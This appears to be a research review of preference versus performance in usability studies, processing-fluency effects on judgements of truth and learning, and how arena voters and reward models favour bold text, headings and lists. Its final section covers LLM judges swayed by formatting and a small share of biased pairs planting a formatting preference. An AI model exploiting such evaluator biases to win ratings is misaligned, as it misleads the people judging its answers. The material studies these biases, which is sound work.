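In 1994, Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring usability* compared how much people like a system (preference) with how well they can use it (performance), using data from 57 published papers. In about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the design they performed better with. Across 113 comparisons between two designs for the same task, preference and performance correlated at 0.44. Nielsen later found a correlation of 0.53 for websites.

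In a 2000 experiment by Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk, 87 people solved 20 problems by looking up information about programming. The time they took had almost no correlation with the quality of their solutions. If speed and quality can be this weakly related, a single preference can't closely predict both. The researchers recommended measuring speed, accuracy and satisfaction separately.

Hornbæk and Law (2007) tried to answer the question with raw data in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. They requested the data behind 386 papers and obtained 73 usable sets of results.

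| Measures compared | Studies | Average correlation | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | 54 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Satisfaction and speed | 45 | 0.20 | 81% |
| Satisfaction and accuracy | 39 | 0.16 | 86% |

The relationship is common but small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in the other, so satisfaction explains about 4% of the variation in speed. Another way to interpret *r* is to pick two users' results at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the more satisfied user was also the faster one is

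$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 56% for a correlation of 0.20, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and just under 65% for Nielsen and Levy's correlation of 0.44.

The average difference in performance between preferred designs and others can still be large enough to matter. In studies where people named a favourite, they made errors about 13% of the time with the designs they preferred and 18% with the others. They were also about 20% faster with their favourites.

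The two meta-analyses disagree partly because Nielsen and Levy compared average scores for designs, while Hornbæk and Law correlated individual people's scores. Some people give everything a high rating and some are quick with any design. These differences weaken the correlation between individual scores but largely cancel out in an average, so a group's average preference is a better guide than one person's rating. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the group shares, so even thousands of votes in an arena can't cancel out a general liking for bold text.

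The timing of satisfaction ratings also matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), which covers 90 usability tests, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 among measures collected task by task. When users rated their satisfaction only once for the whole test, its correlations with the other measures were only 0.16 to 0.24. Someone who rates a whole session has to remember and combine many tasks, and probably gives some of them too much weight.

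None of these figures measures how closely liking a text is related to understanding it. Hornbæk and Law studied interaction with computers, so they excluded some experiments in which people only read. The studies they included mostly measured accuracy by error rates and task completion. A few measured something closer to comprehension, such as an expert's assessment of the work, and in those studies speed and quality were not reliably related. The link between satisfaction and comprehension could well be weaker than 0.16.

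### Realistic pictures and crowded maps

*When Users Want What's Not Best for Them* (Andre and Wickens, 1995) collects cases in which preference and performance clearly conflict. The best-known later examples come from research for the US Navy. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) compares displays that showed ships and aircraft as miniature 3-D pictures with displays that used plain military symbols. Users preferred the pictures and expected to perform better with them, but they were consistently better at identifying the symbols.

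Realistic pictures of aircraft are hard to tell apart because real aircraft look alike, whereas military symbols were designed to be easy to distinguish. A 3-D view can also hide which way an aircraft is flying. In one of Smallman and St. John's illustrations, two aircraft seem to be heading the same way, but one is flying level towards the southeast and the other is descending towards the east.

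Smallman and St. John tested two tools for people who monitor a busy display and have to catch up after an interruption. One listed the important changes in a table. It improved response times by as much as 80%, and people no longer missed any changes. The other replayed recent events at high speed. People did worse with the replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and fellow researchers had expected the replay to help.

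In that case, people underestimated the structured format. Smallman and St. John's explanation is that people trust displays that resemble natural scenes, because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete. Their results show that people can be wrong in either direction about which format will help them, but don't suggest that people overvalue tables or lists.

Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, tested students with weather maps. Adding variables that the task didn't require made students slower and less accurate, yet they favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were as likely as students to prefer realistic maps and more likely to choose maps with unnecessary weather variables, even though they too were slower and less accurate with complex maps.

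The meteorologists may have had a reason, since a forecaster at work has to do more than answer an experimenter's question. Hegarty has said the extra information could be useful in some situations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*. Stevens and Carlson, in *Is simpler always better?*, note that added detail sometimes helps people make spatial judgments and sometimes overloads them.

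*The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays* (Hegarty, 2011) argues that no display is best for every task. Tables are better for looking up a value, and graphs for noticing a trend. A reader who prefers the graph may be thinking about trends while the experimenter is timing how quickly people find a value. Some preferences that look like mistakes will therefore be disagreements about what the display is for.

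Performance measures can also miss things that users notice. In *A comparison between performance and preference trade-offs in a data entry task*, MacLean, Barnard and Wilson (1985) compared the time people took with the method they preferred, and concluded that relying on time alone may hide drawbacks. For example, a method could be two seconds faster but tiring to use all day, and in a ten-minute test, preference might be the only measure that reveals this.

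### Links, indexes and fonts

Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings*, studied something closer to document layout. They asked people to find answers online and on paper, with two ways of searching in each medium. Some online documents had links between related information, and some paper documents had cross-references. People rated their confidence in each answer as they worked, and afterwards rated how fast each method had been.

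| Way of finding answers | Time | Correct answers | Confidence while working | Speed rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with links | 83 seconds | 77% | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Online, keyword search | 107 seconds | 78% | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Paper, with cross-references | 121 seconds | 76% | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Paper, with an index | 105 seconds | 77% | 8.9 | 4.3 |

Online keyword search and the paper index took almost the same time, but people remembered the online search as much faster. They also rated the cross-referenced paper as slightly faster than the index, although it took 17 seconds longer. These later ratings matched what the designer had predicted before the experiment. If the researchers had collected only the ratings, they might have concluded that the designer's intuition was perfect.

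The confidence ratings were more informative. People were more confident when their answers were correct, and least confident with the cross-referenced paper, which was also the slowest method. But accuracy barely differed among the four methods, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have been less confident with a method that led to more wrong answers.

*Towards Individuated Reading Experiences* (Wallace et al., 2022) studied how fonts affect reading on a screen. People read about 35% faster in their fastest font than in their slowest, with no loss of comprehension. Their preferred font was often not their fastest.

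Chance can produce much of this pattern. Suppose a reader tries five fonts that suit them equally well, but their speed varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 10%. The fastest of the five results will typically be about a quarter faster than the slowest. The reader's favourite font will be fastest only one time in five, so their preference will usually look mistaken even though no other font was better. Researchers have to measure each person several times in each font, and check that the same font is consistently fastest, to find out whether readers choose badly.

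### Why people choose the worse design

One reason is that people often judge a design before they have used it. They can see whether it looks tidy or modern, but they have to guess how it will work. The replay tool's weakness, for example, showed only when people had to watch the past and the present at once. Arena voters have at least read the answers they compare, but a voter who hasn't yet tried to follow instructions for fixing a tap may not notice that a step is missing.

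Readers also notice effort more easily than their own mistakes. They feel the delay when they have to hunt for a fact, but someone who misunderstands the tablet instructions and takes two tablets after missing a day may feel as sure as someone who understood them. Similarly, Smallman and St. John found that people using displays misjudged distances in 3-D scenes without realising it and were overconfident about their ability to spot changes.

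This explanation fits the data from Hornbæk and Law, who separated mistakes made during a task, such as following a wrong link, from mistakes in the final result. Mistakes during the task had a correlation of 0.44 with slowness, compared with only 0.16 for mistakes in the result. Following a wrong link slows users down because they have to go back, but they can reach a wrong final answer without losing any time. Users could therefore be pleased with a design that had led them quickly to the wrong answer.

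Hornbæk and Law's evidence on whether people can judge their own performance is less clear. The correlation between people's accuracy and their own assessment of it averaged 0.22 in six studies, and the correlation between actual and perceived speed averaged 0.30 in five. They call such correlations negligible because neither was reliably different from zero, but both averages are higher than the correlations for general satisfaction. With so few studies, it would be safer to say that we don't know how well people can judge their own performance.

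Attractive designs may also seem easier to use. In 1995, Kurosu and Kashimura showed people 26 layouts for a cash machine screen. The layouts that people found more beautiful also tended to seem easier to use, with a correlation of about 0.59. Accelerant Research, a market research company, describes a person who struggled to navigate a website but still rated it very easy to use, and mentioned its calming colours and photographs.

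Kurosu and Kashimura's participants only looked at the screens, so their ratings were guesses. In 2000, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had people use a simulated cash machine. The machine's appearance, but not its actual usability, still affected how usable people thought it was afterwards.

Later research did not always find this. In 2012, Tuch and colleagues had 80 people shop in one of four versions of an online store. Each version was either attractive or unattractive, and either easy or hard to use. The store's appearance had no effect on how usable people found it, but people who had struggled to use it rated its appearance lower. Tuch and colleagues had made two of the versions very hard to use, and they suggest that frustration made people like the store's appearance less.

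Both results could be right if appearance influences people until a design's faults become too frustrating to ignore. A badly organised text may seldom frustrate readers that much. If an editor turns an argument into bullets and drops the word "because", readers can still get through the page without trouble, and may even find it easier to read. People also often take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is true.

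### When is a preference worth trusting?

Preferences should be most reliable when people have used a design for the task that matters, found out how well they did, and had to do extra work because of its faults. A mechanic who has repaired ten engines with two manuals knows which one led to rework, but skimming both in a shop would mainly have shown which one looks clearer.

Experience may help people prefer the layouts that work best for them, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, Kissel (1995) had 12 people look up account numbers by typing a command, using a menu or scrolling through a list. Five rated the list best, although the menu was faster. All 12 rated the typed command worst, which was consistent with their times. Ratings were more likely to match performance among people who had used computers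 for longer and knew more kinds of software.

Twelve people are too few to establish much, and the meteorologists' map choices suggest that knowing the subject isn't enough to make people choose the layout that helps them most. The difference may be feedback, since people who have used many programs have often had to wait for slow ones, while a meteorologist who reads a map slightly less accurately may never find out.

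Readers' preferences are a reasonable first guide to which layouts help them find a fact, because readers notice how long they spend looking and usually know whether they have found it. They are less likely to notice that a reason is missing or that they skipped a qualification, so researchers need to test comprehension with questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Liking and understanding the same text

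Few recent studies of text have measured both liking and comprehension, and their results are mixed. Méndez and Such's scrolling animation and Nishida and colleagues' subtitles improved people's impressions but did not reliably improve their scores, whereas Hu and colleagues' readers correctly found the coloured circles distracting. In older experiments, QuikScan improved scores but not impressions, and Jansen's bulleted lists could raise evaluations but also weaken memory for the surrounding text.

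These studies don't show how often an individual prefers the layout that helps them most. Méndez and Such gave each person only one format, so no participant could compare formats. The other two recent studies tested subtitles and small graphics, which are very different from headings and bullets.

A direct test would give each reader several texts as plain paragraphs and several with headings and bullets. The wording would stay the same, and the test would vary which texts got which layout. Readers would choose a favourite layout before the comprehension questions and again after seeing their scores. If many changed their minds, that would suggest votes cast without feedback don't reflect something readers care about.

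The tests would have to be long to limit the effect of chance on scores. If every reader preferred the layout that helped them more, but chance affected their measured difference in scores twice as much as the layout did, the correlation between the true and measured differences would be 1/√5, or about 0.45. By the formula given earlier, readers would then score higher with their preferred layout only about 65% of the time. An experimenter who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that about a third of them had chosen badly.

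## Does text that is easy to read seem truer or better?

Easy-to-read text can make its author seem more intelligent and make a task it describes seem quicker. It can also leave readers too confident about what they will remember. It may make statements seem truer, but that effect is usually small, and recent experiments did not find it. Most of these studies changed fonts, colours or vocabulary, so they are only indirect evidence about headings and bullets.

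### How ease could pass for quality

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read or think about something. According to the fluency account, readers treat that feeling as evidence about the text because they don't notice what caused it.

Suppose two leaflets give identical advice about repotting an orchid, one in crisp black type and the other in pale grey. Someone reading the black one notices that it is easy to read but doesn't think about the ink. If a friend asks whether the advice is right, the reader can't easily check, so the ease of reading counts in its favour. The same feeling of ease can also influence the reader's judgement of whether the author knows about orchids and whether repotting is much work.

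If this is right, readers who realise that the grey ink made the leaflet hard to read should stop holding the difficulty against the advice. If readers simply dislike ugly pages, knowing about the ink should make no difference.

Experimenters also have to rule out the possibility that readers rate a text higher because they understood it better. Headings that make an argument easier to follow may also improve understanding, and those readers could be right to give it a higher rating. Changing the colour of the ink is less likely to affect understanding, so it is a better test of whether reading ease itself raises ratings, but it doesn't closely resemble what an editor does.

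### Do readable statements seem truer?

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half of the statements were about obscure cities. Some were shown in blue or red, which were easy to see against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often than chance, but not the others.

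The effect was tiny. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give it as *d* = 0.13.

Repetition has a larger effect. In a 1977 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people heard 40 statements and later heard half of them again. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones, and a meta-analysis that Silva and colleagues cite found an average effect of 0.49. Researchers have also studied repetition much more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

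Having heard a statement before gives us some reason to believe it. People mostly say what they think is true, and a fact has only one true version but many possible false ones, so we are more likely to hear the true version twice. Printing a statement in blue ink doesn't give readers a comparable reason to believe it.

Other experiments on colour contrast produced very different results. Silva and colleagues list effect sizes from 0.12 to 1.65, which makes it hard to trust any one of them. The results may vary because ease of reading matters mainly in comparison with other text, an idea that Wänke and Hansen (2015) discuss in a review. A readable statement might seem especially true after several that were hard to read. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke tested this in 2008 and found an effect of 0.51. If they were right, people who compare two answers side by side, as arena voters do, could be especially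 prone to this bias.

But the result may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two similar experiments online. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier. Yet they did not judge those statements truer, even when an easy-to-read statement suddenly followed a series of hard-to-read ones. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with those of the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

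People can also learn to take ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, people judged obviously true or false statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and found out after each one whether they were right. The true statements were always in faint, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. When people then judged statements they knew nothing about, they tended to believe the faint ones. Silva and colleagues found this lesson harder to teach when repetition, rather than colour, made statements easy to process, which suggests people have had more practice linking repetition with truth.

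If formatting influences belief in the same way, readers might learn to ignore it, but they would need feedback. Unkelbach's participants got feedback within seconds, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### Do long words make an author seem clever?

Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested in five experiments whether such language has that effect.

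In the first experiment, 71 students read part of an application essay for a graduate course in English literature. In one version, Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students said whether they would admit the applicant and how sure they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other experiments, participants rated the author's intelligence out of 7.

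| Text | Difference between versions | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays (admission score) | Original words or longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Anonymous passage by Descartes | Simpler or more complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology dissertation abstract | Long words replaced or kept | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Application essay | Times New Roman or a hard-to-read font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
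| Application essay | Normal printing or low toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The essays in the first experiment might have scored badly because the thesaurus produced clumsy or inaccurate wording. The dissertation experiment makes this less likely to be the only reason, because equally mechanical replacements improved the ratings when the new words were shorter. Readers who knew that Descartes was the author also rated the simpler translation higher than the more complex one (6.5, compared with 5.6).

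The last experiment tested what happens when readers can see why a text is hard to read. Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner, then printed copies that were faint and streaky. Students who read these copies rated the author as more intelligent. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they recognised the printer's fault and overcorrected for it.

That fits the fluency account, but so would the opposite result. In the font experiment, the instructions were in the same strange font as the essay so that students would blame the experimenter for it, and all five students whom Oppenheimer interviewed afterwards did. It is unclear why students still marked the author down if they knew that the author hadn't chosen the font. Perhaps a faulty printer is a more obvious cause of difficulty than a font, but unless researchers can say beforehand which causes are obvious enough,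 the theory can explain either outcome. Oppenheimer acknowledges that this needs more research.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports *p* < 0.05 for the first two experiments, but its test statistics correspond to *p*-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. For the font experiment, Oppenheimer used a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.10. The results are mostly in the same direction, so a real effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

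Short words may not always make a better impression. Oppenheimer studied needlessly long words, and he notes that specialists may find their own jargon easy to read and distrust an author who avoids it.

### Do readable instructions seem easier to follow?

*If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reports three small experiments in which students read the same instructions either in Arial, a plain font, or in a harder font that looks like brushwork or handwriting. In one, 20 students estimated how long an exercise routine would take, and the average was 8 minutes with the plain font and 15 with the harder one. For a Japanese recipe, another 27 students gave average estimates of 23 and 36 minutes, respectively. A further 19 thought a restaurant cook would need more skill to make the dish when the recipe was harder to read.

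People who read the plain font were also more willing to try the exercise (4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9) and the recipe (4.2, compared with 2.9). Readers of the two fonts remembered the instructions about equally well, though with only two memory questions, the experiments could easily have missed a difference.

The effects on estimated time were around *d* = 0.9, but with only 20 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.8. If the effect is real, it has practical value. A patient who expects an exercise to be quick is more likely to agree to try it, even if the clearer leaflet taught them nothing more about it. But an easy-to-read chatbot answer could also make a difficult repair look manageable to someone who should call an electrician.

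### The feeling of having learned

In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) had people study words in larger or smaller type and predict how likely they were to remember each one. People predicted they would be more likely to remember words in larger type, but type size had little relationship to what they recalled.

Chang and Brainerd (2022), in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, later pooled the experiments on this illusion. In a correction, they report that larger type raises people's predictions of how much they will remember by *g* = 0.39 (95% CI 0.34 to 0.44). This effect is much better established than the effect of colour on judgments of truth.

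However, large type may raise people's predictions of what they will remember because they believe large words are more memorable, perhaps from seeing headlines and warnings, rather than because the words are easier to read. Blake and Castel (2018) tested the role of such beliefs by telling people about research that implied a memory advantage for large fonts. A reader who expects to remember a bold phrase may also be relying on a belief, and one that is often correct, since marking a few well-chosen words helps people remember them. But the reader would be wrong to assume that they will also remember or understand the rest of the page better.

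The illusion may also be weaker with ordinary prose. In one set of experiments, larger type raised predictions for short sentences but not for long ones, apparently because reading the long ones left less attention for the type.

Carpenter and colleagues found a similar illusion with speech in 2013. Students who watched a fluent lecturer rated their own learning higher than students who watched a halting one, but they had not learned more. The experiment varied the lecturer's delivery, so it is better evidence of the general danger of judging learning by how smoothly it went than of any effect of formatting.

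### Is text better learned when it is harder to read?

If easy reading makes people overconfident, text that is harder to read might make them concentrate. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that students learned more from class materials in hard-to-read fonts. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* gives the usual explanation, which is that people first respond to a problem with a quick, intuitive answer. An awkward font makes the problem feel difficult, so they distrust that answer and think more carefully. According to Learning and the Brain, one team designed a font called Sans Forgetica for this purpose.

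Larger tests have mostly not supported the idea that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning. One early experiment found that people solved more syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, when the font was hard to read (*d* = 0.64). FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large international project found an effect of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.01. The best-known experiment used maths problems whose obvious answer is wrong. When researchers pooled it with 16 attempts to replicate it, they found that a hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve the problems.

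Those were reasoning tasks, but the results for learning are no better. In 2018, Xie and colleagues pooled experiments on learning from hard-to-read text and found no benefit for recall or transfer. The script-like font in Beege and colleagues' experiment also made no significant difference to learning.

There are some exceptions. *Can very small font size enhance memory?* reports 11 experiments in which people remembered words better in both very small and large type than in medium type. Korn, Ries and colleagues tested whether a hard-to-read font makes people less likely to change their choice when the same options are described differently. They found no reliable effect in experiments with 158 and 271 people, but some effect in a preregistered one with 732. Neither result is a good reason to print a textbook in very small or hard-to-read type.

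Gaps in a text sometimes helped McNamara and colleagues' knowledgeable readers, but an awkward font doesn't help, probably because the extra effort achieves something different. To fill a gap in an explanation of the heart, a reader has to think about how the heart works, but to read a strange font, they only have to work out the letters. An awkward font could even do harm if, as Song and Schwarz found, it makes people less willing to follow the instructions. Hard-to-read type is therefore not a remedy for overconfidence. A few questions at the end of a chapter would be better, because they show readers what they haven't understood.

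### What about headings and bullets?

*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists 30 experiments that varied features such as fonts, background contrast, rhyme and the familiarity of names. Headings and bullets could also make reading feel easier, but they change how people search and what they remember too. If readers trust a formatted text more, researchers can't assume that ease is the reason.

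Of the layout experiments described earlier, the one on the Drug Facts label comes closest to testing the fluency account. How understandable students found a text did not predict how much it changed their beliefs, and in the advertisement about deleting emails, lists were no more persuasive than a paragraph. This is some evidence against the idea that tidy formatting makes people believe whatever a text says. But every version of the aspirin text was accurate, so the experiment could not show whether bullets make a false claim more convincing.

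Recent studies of AI-written text can't settle this either, because they changed the wording without isolating the layout. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning rated three versions of research abstracts. They gave the highest ratings, including for trustworthiness, to abstracts written by a human and edited by an AI, and the lowest to abstracts the AI wrote from the full paper.

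All three versions described the same research, so the extra trust came from the writing. That trust may have been reasonable, since an abstract that states its results clearly gives readers more to judge. The researchers had told the AI to keep to 150–200 words, use short sentences and state the paper's aims, results and conclusions, so its edits could change the length and content as well as the style. Participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, but their guesses affected their ratings, which makes it even harder to explain the ratings by ease of reading alone.

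Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found that 20 experts in language technology rated passages from research papers as clearer and more exciting after an AI had improved them. The AI's versions tended to have longer and more complex words than the originals, although Oppenheimer's results might lead us to expect simpler ones. Perhaps these experts were so used to formal vocabulary that it didn't slow them down, or perhaps the AI had improved something else, such as the links between sentences. The experts rated how clear the passages seemed, so we can't tell from these ratings whether they understood them any better.

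## How strongly do reward models and arena voters favour formatted answers?

Arena voters modestly favour answers with more bold text, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the formatting itself. When two answers have the same content and only one is visibly structured, people usually choose the structured one, and reward models usually score it higher. Training on even a slight preference can produce a chatbot that formats nearly everything.

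### Formatting in arena votes

The basic Bradley–Terry model predicts votes only from the gap between two AI models' general scores. To see whether formatting also predicts them, Zilinskas and colleagues added the differences between the two answers to that gap:

$$s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f$$

Here Δ_f is the amount of feature f in answer A minus the amount in answer B, in standard deviations, and γ_f measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. Each extra standard deviation multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ_f. For bold text the multiplier was 1.19, which gives the 54-to-46 split mentioned earlier.

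The estimates depend a lot on what else is in the model:

| Feature | Change in win odds, feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates for headings and lists fall by about 60% when the other formatting features are added, because an answer with headings usually has bold text and lists too. In the last column, the estimate for lists is not reliably different from zero, and the estimate for bold corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47 in an otherwise even contest. A more varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning (+16.8%) than any kind of formatting.

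The estimate for bold text also depends on whether the analysis includes the models' general scores, because some models both use more bold and win more often for other reasons. When the researchers left those scores out of the fullest analysis, the estimate rose from 11% to 29%.

None of these columns gives the effect of adding bold text to an unchanged answer. The middle column may overstate that effect by including votes that longer answers won by being more complete. The last column could understate it if formatting wins votes partly by making long answers bearable to read. Neither adjusts for whether an answer was correct. A model that has understood a question may find it easier to pick out the phrase that deserves bold type, so a better answer could explain both the bold text and the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps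 the content fixed could separate these explanations.

Voters seem to favour formatting more when it suits the request. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning when the request was for code, but 6% lower odds when it was for a piece of writing. Bold text was associated with winning in requests for advice (+39%), summaries (+35%) and explanations (+27%), but not in translations, where it has no obvious use. The researchers sorted requests into types with simple keyword rules, so these comparisons are rough.

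Formatting also doesn't decide most votes. Even the fullest analysis, using both models' scores and every measured feature, identified the winner in only 64% of votes. But a small advantage can matter when models are closely matched. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

### Why does bold matter less in longer conversations?

About 89% of the votes came after a single question. In those votes, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% when the user had asked at least one follow-up. In otherwise even contests, that corresponds to winning about 57% and 52% of the time. The researchers limited the influence of extreme cases in this analysis, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 19%. Adjusting for length and language reduced the increases in odds to 16% and 3%. The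 association with varied vocabulary was similar in both groups, at 16% and 14%.

Voters may rely on appearance when they have little other information. After one answer from each model, bold text may be the easiest difference to see. After three, voters also know which model followed a correction and which repeated its mistake.

But users decide whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru can vote at once, while someone drafting a letter may ask for several revisions and care mostly about the wording. People may also continue because both first answers were poor.

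The way the researchers counted bold text could also contribute. They added up the bold phrases in all of a model's answers before the vote, so ten extra phrases could be a striking difference after one answer and a minor one after five. This can't be the whole explanation, because they counted lists the same way and the association with lists barely fell (from 9% to 8%).

### Pairs that differ in one feature

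In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in structure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 100 short questions from an arena. It then rewrote each answer to make it more structured without changing anything else, and rewrote the result to undo the change. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original answer, because rewriting can introduce small changes of its own.

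Similar pairs tested the effect of length, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the pairs, and three people voted on each one.

The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as the majority of human voters did. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, a lower rate than for any other feature. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

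So the reward models largely match people's preferences on structure, but not on some other features. For example, people chose the version with more jargon only 21% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. People chose the longer answer 34% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60% of the time.

The low disagreement on structure doesn't mean that reward models can tell when structure is useful, though. Suppose people and a reward model each pick the structured version 89.5% of the time, but choose their exceptions independently. They would disagree whenever exactly one of them picked the plain version, which has a probability of

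$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 0.19$$

The observed 15% is only a little lower. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared general preference, and there is little sign that the models favour paragraphs on the same questions as people do.

The human figure may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use. The instructions told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, and the two answers had nearly the same content.

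That similarity helps reconcile the 89.5% with the weak association for lists in the French votes. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for structure can decide the choice almost every time. In an arena, one answer may be more accurate or complete, and a slight preference for structure will seldom outweigh that. The reward models' training data falls between the two. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time.

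### Earlier tests, and how little data it takes

In an earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a format such as bold text and removed it without changing the words. They made 200 pairs of formatted and unformatted answers for each format. An evaluator that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time, if ties count as half a win.

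| Evaluator | Chose bold version | Chose list version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84% |

These evaluators are now old, but their differences are still informative. ArmoRM almost always favoured bold text but had no preference about lists, so a reward model can have one formatting bias without another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining reduced its preference for bold but increased its preference for lists.

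Formatting could also reverse a judgment about content. Zhang and colleagues describe two correct solutions to a question about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 initially ranked the solution with the more rigorous mathematics higher. When the researchers put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one higher instead.

They also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example containing the format from the training data, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was labelled as better than the plain one. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%, and for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Even 0.14%, or about one pair in 700, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

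Such a small number of pairs is probably enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in their bullets, so the reward model can't learn anything else from the label. Real preference data contains few pairs like this. The preferred answer can also be clearer, longer or more accurate, and any of those differences could explain the label. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model can learn to prefer bullets, but doesn't estimate how much biased data developers actually use.

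### How a 55% preference becomes near-constant formatting

Suppose that when two answers have the same content, 55% of voters choose the formatted one. A chatbot that matched this split would format about 55% of its answers, but chatbots are trained to score highly rather than to match the split.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A common training method then looks for the chatbot with the highest value of

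$$\text{average score} - \eta \times \text{distance from the original chatbot}$$

The second term penalises the chatbot for changing too much, and η (eta) sets the size of the penalty. If the distance is the usual one, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best solution has a simple form. Let *p*₀ be the share of answers that the chatbot formatted before training and *p* the share afterwards. Then

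$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times e^{0.20/\eta}$$

The smaller the penalty, the more training magnifies the same difference of 0.20:

| Penalty η | Share formatted, starting from 50% | Share formatted, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 in one training method and an initial penalty of 0.01 in another, so the settings in the lower rows are realistic. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and developers may stop well before it, but training still pushes the model towards formatted answers. The 45% of voters who preferred plain text affect the result only by making the difference in score smaller.

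The outcome would be better if the reward model could distinguish the questions that suit formatting. The 55% might be an average of recipes, where nearly everyone wants a list, and condolence letters, where almost nobody does. A reward model that had learned this would score lists higher only for recipes, and further training would make the chatbot better at choosing when to use them. If the reward model has learned only the average, the chatbot ends up formatting almost everything. The 89.5% from Bharadwaj and colleagues can't go into the formula directly, because it measures how often the structured version scored higher and not by how much.

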